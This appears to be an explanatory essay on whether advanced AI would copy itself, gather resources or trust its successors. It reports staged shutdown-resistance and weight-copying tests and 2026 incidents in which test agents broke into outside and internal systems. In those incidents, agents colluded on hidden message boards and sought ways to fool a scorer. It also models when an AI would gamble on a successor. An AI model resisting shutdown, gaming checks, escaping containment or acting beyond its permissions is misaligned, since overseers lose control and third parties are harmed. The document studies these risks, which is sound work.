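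Testing can miss behaviour that is rare per task but frequent in wide use. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 trials and sees no attempts at unauthorised copying. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the developer can't confidently rule that rate out. At that rate, a system doing a million similar tasks a day would make about 300 attempts daily. More trials could rule out lower rates, but only if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

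That assumption has failed in software far simpler than a superintelligence. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast digital organisms (small self-copying programs) could replicate. After each mutation, Ofria's system tested the mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they were in the test environment. Ofria then randomised the test inputs so the organisms couldn't easily recognise them. They evolved to perform replication-boosting tasks only some of the time, which let some fast replicators pass the test.

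The organisms had no plan and did not know what a test was. Deleting those that failed the test left those that passed it, but passing did not mean that an organism replicated slowly. A superintelligence with aims of its own could also deliberately deceive its testers, since passing the test would get it deployed and give it more influence.

Some developers might also deploy a system they knew was imperfect, because a rival was close behind or because the system could end a pandemic. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a superintelligence that made unauthorised copies, the chance that at least one did would be about 64%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, since developers use similar methods and learn from each other's accidents. Carlsmith also mentions the pharmaceutical industry, where competition is fierce but regulation and legal liability seem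 to have prevented a race to the bottom on safety.

The argument from usefulness applies only to systems that someone chooses to deploy. A superintelligence could escape its training or test environment before anyone had decided whether it was fit to use.

### Four cases

Whether an AI is aligned with its operator and whether its copies are authorised are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

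| Case | Example | Would it stop if its operator asked? | Who answers for the resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, authorised | A company tells its AI to run 10,000 instances and rent the computers for them | Yes | The company |
| Aligned, unauthorised | An employee secretly has the company's AI set up copies for a private business | Yes, if the employee asks | The employee, if anyone finds out |
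| Misaligned, authorised | A company starts the copies itself, unaware that they have other aims | Perhaps only while the company can force it to | The company, at least on paper |
| Misaligned, unauthorised | An AI sets up a copy on rented servers to avoid retraining | Probably not | Possibly nobody |

Most stories about escaping AI belong in the bottom row. A misaligned AI doesn't need to steal its own weights or find a way to pay for servers if its developer is already making copies and paying to run them. Its best strategy may be to do good work and wait for the company to expand.

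### Aligned with whom

An aligned AI might also make many copies of itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an AI that manages a company's supply chain, where gathering resources may be an effective way to do the job. If the owner has told it to make as much money as possible and set no limits, the owner may want the extra copies and computers.

Conitzer takes this to an extreme in a series of imagined memoirs by humans who are aligned with ants. In one, the humans have filled Mars with laboratories and are expanding through the galaxy, all to protect ants that don't know what a planet is. The humans leave the anthills alone because the ants hold them sacred.

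Conitzer's stories are thought experiments about what successful alignment could mean, not forecasts, but they raise a problem for accountability. The laboratories serve the ants, yet no ant could answer for the laboratories. Similarly, a superintelligence that faithfully served a person might come to control assets that the person couldn't understand well enough to supervise, even with full access to the accounts.

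An operator might also understand what the AI is doing and want to keep it secret. A person could use a superintelligence aligned with them to build up a fortune behind a chain of companies in several countries. The AI would answer to its owner, but no court or tax office could identify that owner. Better alignment with the owner makes this worse. A thousand loyal copies of the AI might keep a secret that a thousand human accountants would be very unlikely to keep, since any of the accountants might refuse to help or go to the police. An AI whose alignment included respect for the law would refuse, so calling alignment "solved" means little without specifying whose wishes the AI is to follow and within what limits.

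Publishing a model's weights creates a different problem, because anyone who retrains a copy can undo some or all of its safety training. A very intelligent model might refuse to help with this, but it can't prevent it, because a model stored in a file does nothing until someone runs it. A developer could therefore solve alignment for the model it releases without solving it for the copies other people retrain. If a million people downloaded a superintelligence, one of them would be enough to start a version that tried to spread.

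### What alignment changes

Alignment affects whether a superintelligence would copy itself, for whom, and whether it would stop when asked, but it doesn't remove the ability. An AI that has never made an unauthorised copy because its operator wouldn't like it is still able to make one, and a new operator might have different wishes.

Developers can limit the ability by other means, such as restricting what the system can reach, but this makes the system less useful. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans may tell the ants things but may not act on the world themselves. When a fungus attacks the colonies, the ants die because the humans can't explain infectious disease to them. Conitzer wonders whether even an AI that only answers questions would try to get more computing power to answer them better, and whether someone would eventually give in and let it act.

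A willingness to shut down when asked is probably the most valuable trait that alignment affects, because it lets people correct their other mistakes, including authorising too many copies. It works only if the request reaches every copy and comes from someone the copies obey. Copies that would shut down at their operator's request will keep running if the operator has died or no longer knows where they are.

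## Whether an AI can trust its own copies and successors

An AI can lose control of its own copies, just as people can. If it starts a copy of itself on another machine, or builds a more capable replacement, it may be unable to stop the new system later. If the new system turns out to have different goals, the AI will have used its resources to create a rival. Some people think this problem, called successor alignment, is hard enough to keep a misaligned AI from improving itself at all.

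### The case that an AI would hold back

The most detailed version of the case comes from a law professor at the University of Houston. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard argument that highly capable AI would endanger people and applies it to an AI that is deciding whether to build a better one:

1. A more capable AI could have a goal that conflicts with its maker's (the orthogonality thesis).
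2. It would then have reasons to take resources from its maker and to stop its maker from switching it off (instrumental convergence).
3. Making sure that a more capable AI shares its maker's goals is hard, whether the maker is a person or an AI.
4. An AI able to improve itself would understand all this.
5. So it would not build a more capable successor until it had solved alignment for itself.

In Salib's example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware its maker runs on, and when the maker tries to interfere, the stronger AI destroys it.

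Salib doubts that an AI could solve this problem by giving its successor the same goal, because it may not know how to write its own goal down. It may have access to the reward function that its developers used in training, but it could have learned to value something else, as with the agent that came to value keys as well as the chests they opened. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips and it learns to value bending metal into that shape. It then trains a successor with the same reward function. The successor discovers that casting clips in moulds is faster, and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips than the first AI did, but it no longer bends metal, which is what the first AI valued. To pass on its goal, the first AI would have to find it among billions of learned numbers, which is much the same problem that human researchers face.

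Others have made the same point, either earlier or more briefly. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans built a formal model in which an AI whose goal is to make paper clips may refrain from developing new powers because it could not control them. Salib objects that the model lets the AI improve only by creating narrower AIs that specialise in gaining power, and assumes that the AI cannot solve alignment. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* concedes that the hopeful conclusion fails if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. A short forum essay, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes a similar exception for an AI that is "both unaligned and can itself solve alignment".

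A superintelligence is the most likely system to fit that exception, and Salib's own reasoning about timing supports this. Salib considers the order in which an AI might gain three abilities: recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, improving itself, and aligning what it builds. The order matters because an AI that could align its successors before it could build them, for example, would never need to pause. Salib expects recognition of the risk to come first, then self-improvement, then alignment, because each seems to require most of what the previous one requires and more. Nearly everyone can understand why a powerful AI with the wrong goals is dangerous, a few people can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

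Salib predicts from this order that progress will level off around human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say", which would give people time to solve alignment first. But people might push AI to superhuman levels. Salib expects that such an AI would probably solve alignment before people did and then build stronger systems that served its own goals. Once we assume a superintelligence exists, we are past the plateau, and the argument gives the AI a reason to wait that may not last long.

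The plateau has not appeared so far, and developers already use their models to help build the next ones. This is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, because developers decide whether to train a new model, and the current model may have no lasting goal to protect.

*Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, presents the more common view that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that greater ability is useful. The dispute is over whether the improved system would still want what the original wanted, which depends a good deal on how the AI changes itself.

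### Copying, drifting and rebuilding

An exact copy carries the least risk. A computer can check that its files match the original's, and copying involves no training that could teach it the wrong goal. The copy starts with the same dispositions as the original, so it will tend to act as the original would in its place.

Salib grants that exact copies would have identical goals but raises two doubts. One is about goals that refer to the agent itself. The other is that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the same point about safety properties such as openness to correction, which a group may lack even if all its members have them.

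In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes asking agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A copy that keeps running collects new notes, deals with different people and may update its weights, so after a year its priorities may differ from the original's. The AI could limit this drift by giving each copy one short task, deleting it afterwards and forbidding copies of copies. That would work for copies made to do extra work, but not for backups, which must still exist when the original is lost. A file in storage does not drift, but someone or something has to start it when the original is gone.

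Salib's argument is strongest when an AI builds a more capable successor, because the successor needs new training or a new design, and its greater ability makes a mistake harder to undo. Salib argues that it makes no difference whether the AI builds a separate system or retrains itself, because the resulting system will protect whatever goals it then has and may see no reason to return to the old ones.

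But an AI can become more powerful without changing how it thinks. It can get faster chips, use better search tools, build narrow programs for particular jobs or run more copies. In the discussion of *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, another forum essay, one participant suggests that AIs would choose these slower methods. Salib replies that an AI might have to do something as conspicuous as building a chip factory to improve its hardware, and that a very large increase in speed could change what the AI cares about. The second point may be right, but the first seems weak if the AI can rent or buy chips that others have made.

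If the argument works, a misaligned superintelligence that did not trust any redesigned successor would avoid building one, but it would have more reason to collect computers and run exact copies of itself on them.

Some people also doubt that an AI would find it as hard to align its successors as people find it to align AIs. Another participant in the same discussion expects any two AI training processes to produce minds that are more alike than an AI's mind and a human's, which would make the AI's task easier. The AI could also run experiments on copies of itself. Salib replies that a model's goals are hidden in its weights from the model as well as from us. That fairly describes current systems, but a superintelligence would presumably be much better than human researchers at reading weights.

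An AI might not mind much if its goals changed. People differ on this too. Some are horrified by the thought of a machine that rewires them to be content, and others quite like the idea. If several AIs were competing, those that refused to risk any change to their goals could fall behind those that didn't care.

### When the gamble is worth taking

An AI that cannot be sure of its successor may still decide that the odds are good enough. Say that its future is worth V₀ to it if it stays as it is and keeps running, and that there is a chance s that people will shut it down or retrain it anyway. Building a successor brings V₁ if the successor shares its goals, which has probability p, and nothing if it doesn't. An AI that maximises expected value goes ahead when

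p × V₁ > (1 − s) × V₀.

Dividing both sides by V₁ gives the confidence it needs: p must be greater than (1 − s) × V₀ / V₁. With V₀ set to 1:

| Situation | V₁ | s | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold gain, no threat of shutdown | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tenfold gain, 90% chance of shutdown | 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Gain of a quarter, no threat of shutdown | 1.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Exact copy as a backup, 10% chance of shutdown | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

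The difficulty of alignment is therefore not enough to show that an AI would hold back. If an AI stood to gain tenfold and faced no threat, it would accept an 89% chance of failure. Salib's conclusion holds only if the odds of success are very low or the AI has little to gain.

A superintelligence that can already do most of what it wants may value a successor only slightly more than its present self. In that case, shown in the third row, it would need to be at least 80% sure that it could trust the successor. A weaker AI with ambitious goals has more reason to take the risk of building one.

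The threat of shutdown weakens the argument for holding back, because an AI with little future to lose can accept much worse odds. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, Salib expects companies to switch off or retrain AIs that don't do what they are told, which gives such an AI a reason to copy its weights out of the company's control. Salib's paper adds that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, so even a model that behaves well may expect a high chance of shutdown.

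But the formula holds only if the successor escapes the threat of shutdown. If the successor runs on the same company's machines and faces the same chance of shutdown, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and s cancels out. A threatened AI would then need the same 10% confidence as an unthreatened one. The threat therefore justifies a riskier gamble only if the successor would be harder to shut down than its maker.

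The formula also gives a failed successor a value of zero. This is about right for an AI that only wants paper clips, since a successor that makes none is as bad as being switched off. For an AI that wants to protect something, a failed successor could be worse than nothing, because it might destroy that thing. If success is worth 10 units and failure is worth −10, p must be above 0.55 in the first row instead of 0.1.

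Small improvements that each look safe can add up to a large risk. Suppose an AI makes ten improvements in a row, each of which makes it a quarter more effective and has a 95% chance of preserving its goals. Every step passes the 80% test. After ten steps the AI is about nine times as effective, but the chance that it still has its original goals is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). By the formula it should still go ahead, so a rational AI may knowingly accept a two in five chance of ending up with different goals. People who had checked the first version's goals would then know much less about the final version's.

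The rule is too strict for an exact copy because it treats a copy with the wrong goals as a total loss, even though the original is still running and the copy is no smarter than the original. The real threshold for a backup is therefore below the 90% in the last row. The AI could usually be more than 90% confident anyway, if its goal is one that a copy can share.

### Goals that refer to the agent itself

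*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes indexical goals, which count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. Its example is someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro and isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. An AI trained to be helpful might want the user to get help, or it might want to be the one who helps. In the second case, an exact copy would be an equally skilled competitor for the chance to help.

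Salib thinks that goals of this kind would be the default, because training has to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little. This argument seems about half right. A model rewarded for its own work could learn "I should finish the task" or "someone should finish the task", and the two lead to different behaviour only when someone else could finish it. Training on solitary tasks therefore doesn't determine which goal the model learns, but rewarding a team of agents for a joint result would favour the second.

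It is also unclear what an AI's "I" would refer to. It might mean a single conversation, every running instance of a model, or the weights together with a particular set of memories. Arbel and colleagues show that the answer affects what an agent loses when a conversation ends. If all instances of a model share one set of goals, the agent loses almost nothing, because the other instances carry on. If each conversation is a separate agent with its own task, that agent ceases to exist. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of models it retires, partly because some models act to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure an AI only if what the company preserves shares that AI's goals. For the same reason, an AI with an indexical goal might not regard a copy of its weights on an outside server as its own escape.

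Whether copies share a goal also affects whether anyone can hold them to account. *How to Count AIs* gives the example of twins, Anna and Betty, who are both content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment, so the law can deter them only by punishing both. A thousand copies of an AI with one shared goal would pose the same problem. Deleting one copy or seizing its money would hardly deter the rest, because they would still be pursuing that goal.

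There is a little evidence on how current models treat the distinction. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI, had models answer a series of questions. Partway through, a notice told them that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered further questions anyway. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. When the researchers changed "allow yourself to be shut down" in the instructions to "allow the machine to be shut down", o3 resisted less, but the other models they tested didn't show this effect. When the researchers told the models that the computer held the only copy of them and that they would never run again, resistance increased in the models that had already shown some.

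Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but a model may also have learned from human writing that characters facing certain death usually fight it. In that case, the added sentence would produce resistance even if the model had no view about copies.

The resistance is also fragile. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that most results for twelve other models in the experiment could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, though only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Behaviour that changes this much with the wording is poor evidence of a settled idea of self. A superintelligence might well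 have such an idea, but we can't infer from these tests what it would be.

An AI with an indexical goal would want to succeed personally, but it might still start a copy to help with some job, much as a business owner hires someone who could one day become a competitor. It would have to offer the copy something in return or keep power over it. Since the copy would have the same indexical goal, it would be no more willing than the original to be deleted when the job was done.

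### What an agent could prove about its successor

A cautious AI might want proof that its successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied whether an agent that relies on formal proof could ever prove this. They called such agents "tiling agents". The LessWrong entry *tiling agents* describes an agent that makes similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same, so the pattern repeats like floor tiles.

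Suppose an agent acts only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and obeys the same rule but thinks faster, and so will find proofs that the agent hasn't found. Take one thing the successor might do, such as opening a valve. The successor will open the valve only if it finds a proof that this is safe. To approve of that in advance, the agent has to establish the following:

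If the axioms prove that opening the valve is safe, then opening the valve is safe.

An agent cannot give a general guarantee that whatever its successor proves will be true. According to Löb's theorem, a consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if the axioms prove X, then X" only when it can also prove X itself. An agent that could give this assurance for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. It could instead look for its own proof about the valve and every other action, but then it would be doing all the successor's thinking beforehand, which it built a faster successor to avoid.

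An agent could avoid this problem by giving its successor weaker axioms, which the agent can prove sound using its own stronger ones. But the successor then has to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation can prove less than the last.

This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even if the agent and its successor have the same goal. It also applies to an exact copy, and even to the agent's own reasoning tomorrow. It therefore looks more like a sign that the standard of proof is too strict than a reason to avoid copying. People make plans without proof that they will still think sensibly next week, and trained models normally act without such a proof too. The theorem rules out one kind of certainty about successors, but a superintelligence could still be 99% confident in them, which is higher than the confidence needed in any row of the table.

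### Copies of one model with conflicting tasks

In an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic tested what happens when instances of the same model have conflicting tasks. Researchers started three instances of one Claude model on separate virtual machines and assigned each to rewrite a program running on a fourth. Each instance had to use a different programming language, so at most one could succeed, and at first none had any information about the others. The researchers observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

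All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own, and some of the code they wrote to do this was self-replicating malware. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, but most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one instance shutting the others out by force or were unfinished when time ran out.

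In many of the truces, the instances realised that their instructions conflicted, removed their malicious code, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. An instance working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had given them. This was much better than sabotage, but it meant three AIs had decided among themselves whose instructions to follow.

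Anthropic concludes that models which are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action more quickly. Its Mythos-class models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Anthropic is therefore cautious about reading the figure for Mythos 5 as a sign that more capable copies get along better.

These instances had the same weights, so the experiment is good evidence that identical weights do not guarantee identical goals. An agent's goals also depend on its instructions and on what it has seen so far. The experiment is much weaker evidence that an AI would fight copies it had made for its own purposes, because people wrote the incompatible instructions and did not mention that there were other agents. A superintelligence could give its copies compatible tasks and tell them about one another.

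In another test, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents had a shared forum, reviewed one another's findings and learned to specialise. Cooperation was harder when each agent had different information. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to make a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four had pointed to the wrong answer, while the facts that only individual agents had pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, whereas a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. So even copies with the same goal may fail to share important information or take it into account.

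Salib suggests that exact copies might trust one another because each can work out what the other will do by asking what it would do itself, a method people can't rely on. The Claude agents did behave very much alike. In a pricing game, groups of three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny. But in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone betrays, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. A superintelligence could work out how it would behave in such a game before it made any copies, and arrange their work so that no copy would gain by betraying the others.

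## What AI agents have done without being told to

The case for expecting an AI to try to copy itself and gain resources has rested mainly on argument and small experiments. AI agents have now also taken access and computing power that nobody had offered them, some of it on other companies' machines. All of these agents were far below superintelligence and were working on tasks that people had set.

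### Staged tests

The earliest evidence of AI models trying to copy themselves came from tests that researchers designed to invite the behaviour. In 2024 Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them come across memos about a new model that would replace them. The computer also held a file that appeared to contain the model's weights. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy the file in about 2% of runs. In another study that year, Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to copy its weights after researchers led it to believe that its developer was retraining it against its values.

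These results are old, and the scenarios were contrived. The researchers gave the model a threat, a reason to resist it and an easy way to do so, all within a few steps, and there were no real weights to take. The tests are evidence that a model will sometimes resist when given all three, but not that it would look for a reason or a way to resist on its own. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication.

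### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

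The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether an AI can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from its own target program. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

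On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes in a store of software packages that other agents also used, and it posted a request for help there. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, took orders from coordinators and agreed on ways to put risky actions on hold. When the first agent was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and far more budget left, and the newer agent then directed much of the work.

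The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include one, so they could have received full marks immediately by submitting the flag.

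The agents turned to Hugging Face, hoping its private datasets held records of other runs with clues about the scorer. On July 10, one agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the processes that serve its datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over a computing environment that someone had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet.

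Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards.

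### What the agents were after

METR had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

| What the agent was interested in | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
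| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Work that another agent had assigned, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting its target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

No row in the table involves survival or copying. The third row comes closest to instrumental convergence. Two thirds of the agents sought access that would be useful for many purposes, often without a clear idea of how it would help with their task, though nearly all of them were trying to pass a test.

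Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR's evidence fits this, but also shows that many agents knew they were doing something they shouldn't. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

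The agents had scruples but applied them inconsistently. One found that it could send email from the environment it had taken over, and asked on the message board whether it could write to a researcher to request access to a dataset. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent accepted the veto. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Many agents also looked for ways to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, but METR found very little reasoning about how to hide it from people.

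### Agents that gave up their own chances

Agents in the group ran some experiments even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. For example, an agent had to crash its own target program to test whether it would restart in an easier version, and could not get it back if the idea failed. One volunteer got permission on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another agreed to try to force a reset of its own machine and never reported back, and the others concluded that the loss was permanent.

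This doesn't look like a drive to survive, though most of the volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets, or that had seen the calculated flag and so believed the scorer would disqualify them. One agent with a large budget hesitated before deciding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that had thought of a way to gather information about the scorer after a run ended decided not to use it in its own run because it judged the risk to its task too high.

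Some agents did help others to their own disadvantage and with nothing to gain. Unlike the Claude instances that sabotaged one another when only one could succeed, these agents had tasks that didn't conflict, and most faced the same obstacle. OpenAI also says it trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

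An AI can therefore be dangerous without caring much about its own survival. Threatening to switch off one agent does little to deter a group whose members will accept being switched off to help the group.

### OpenAI's own research computers

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Starting on July 9, an agent tried to get a modified program accepted in place of its assigned target. It put the program into the shared store under a trusted name, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it.

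On July 19, agents gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's research environment and moved on to others connected to it. The same day, in a separate run, agents based on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. With that access, they took control of a cluster of machines in OpenAI's cloud and changed settings, which may have exposed part of the internal network to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert that day. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

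Earlier agents had obtained the old keys in a break-in. The agents that later used the keys were neither those agents nor copies of them. Access can therefore outlast the agents that first took it, even if none of them intended this.

The habit of using message boards also persisted. In May 2026, agents in training runs were already leaving notes for one another in the same package store. OpenAI replaced the store on July 6, which wiped the notes. Two days later, agents invented a new kind of message board in the replacement. The research model behind most of the attack had done part of its training while the earlier board was available. OpenAI reviewed that training and found that rewards had sometimes reinforced unauthorised communication and the use of tools the agents weren't meant to have, and that serious cases of both became more common as training went on. Earlier in 2026, METR had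 judged that small unauthorised deployments of AI agents inside laboratories were plausible.

### Traces on public websites

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how four independent researchers looked for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. They found thousands of messages from another group of agents on old public wikis, including a dormant German site for software developers. The agents had started posting there in May and made about 13,000 edits in one week in June. They seem to have been working on timed research questions and leaving one another answers. When a human moderator began deleting the pages, the agents made backup copies.

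A few days later, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, many about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also collected access codes that people had left exposed online and used them to get data from a public FBI crime statistics site. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face, because these had permission to use the web and did not need to break out of anything.

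The backup pages are the closest these cases come to self-preservation, though the agents were preserving answers rather than themselves. The pages lasted for months before anyone outside OpenAI publicly linked them to AI agents. There have probably been other incidents that nobody noticed.

### Four incidents with Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real organisations' systems during a test, and the company later found a fourth. In each case the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

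In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an account, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. To pay for the phone number, the model tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service and uploaded the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

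This is the kind of instrumental reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom described. It involved several steps, including an attempt to get money. Mythos 5 seems to have sought the money only to get the phone number it needed for its task. A system that pursues a bigger task in the same way may need much more money.

The other three cases were less extreme, though still serious:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted records.
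- An internal research model concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but on most occasions when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it carried on attacking.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept describing their surroundings as a simulation. It later changed its mind. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other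 is recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between instances and no attempts to evade oversight.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration mistake can't be the whole explanation.

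### Whether any of them wanted to survive or multiply

None of these incidents shows a lasting wish to survive or multiply. The agents took credentials, servers and administrator rights, and recruited other agents that OpenAI had already started. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents decided to wait, and one posted a notice that its line of work was dead.

This is moderately good evidence about these models, but the investigations had limits. METR looked almost entirely at a single week and did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in that analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

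The other problem is that these agents had little to gain from surviving. Submitting an answer ended the run, and a copy on another machine would have earned no points. An agent that cared only about its score would have behaved much as these did, and so might an agent with longer-term aims that saw no opportunity to pursue them. In the staged tests of 2024, models did have something to lose, and a few tried to copy themselves. That result is compatible with the incidents of 2026 if models try to preserve themselves mainly when their goal seems to require it.

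### What this predicts about a superintelligence

Some people see the July attack as proof that AIs want to escape. Others blame a badly built test, with good reason. Impossible tasks, a shared store and missing safeguards all contributed, and OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and agent software that it uses for ChatGPT. But a developer that relies on such measures needs every test to be well built, every connection to be closed and every instruction to be right, and its agents may be looking for one that fails.

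Agents are harder to contain when there are many of them. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 86%. One or two would then escape if the agents can't communicate, but if they can, one discovery is enough to let them all out. Something similar happened when one agent found Hugging Face credentials, which opened the way for hundreds of agents.

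Greater ability could make some of this behaviour rarer. A superintelligence would fail at fewer tasks, so it would have less reason to cheat. It might also have realised that the scorer wasn't checking, and then it would not have attacked Hugging Face. But some tasks are impossible for anyone, and people would give a more capable system harder ones. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board, which fits the earlier argument that long tasks give an agent more reason to gather resources.

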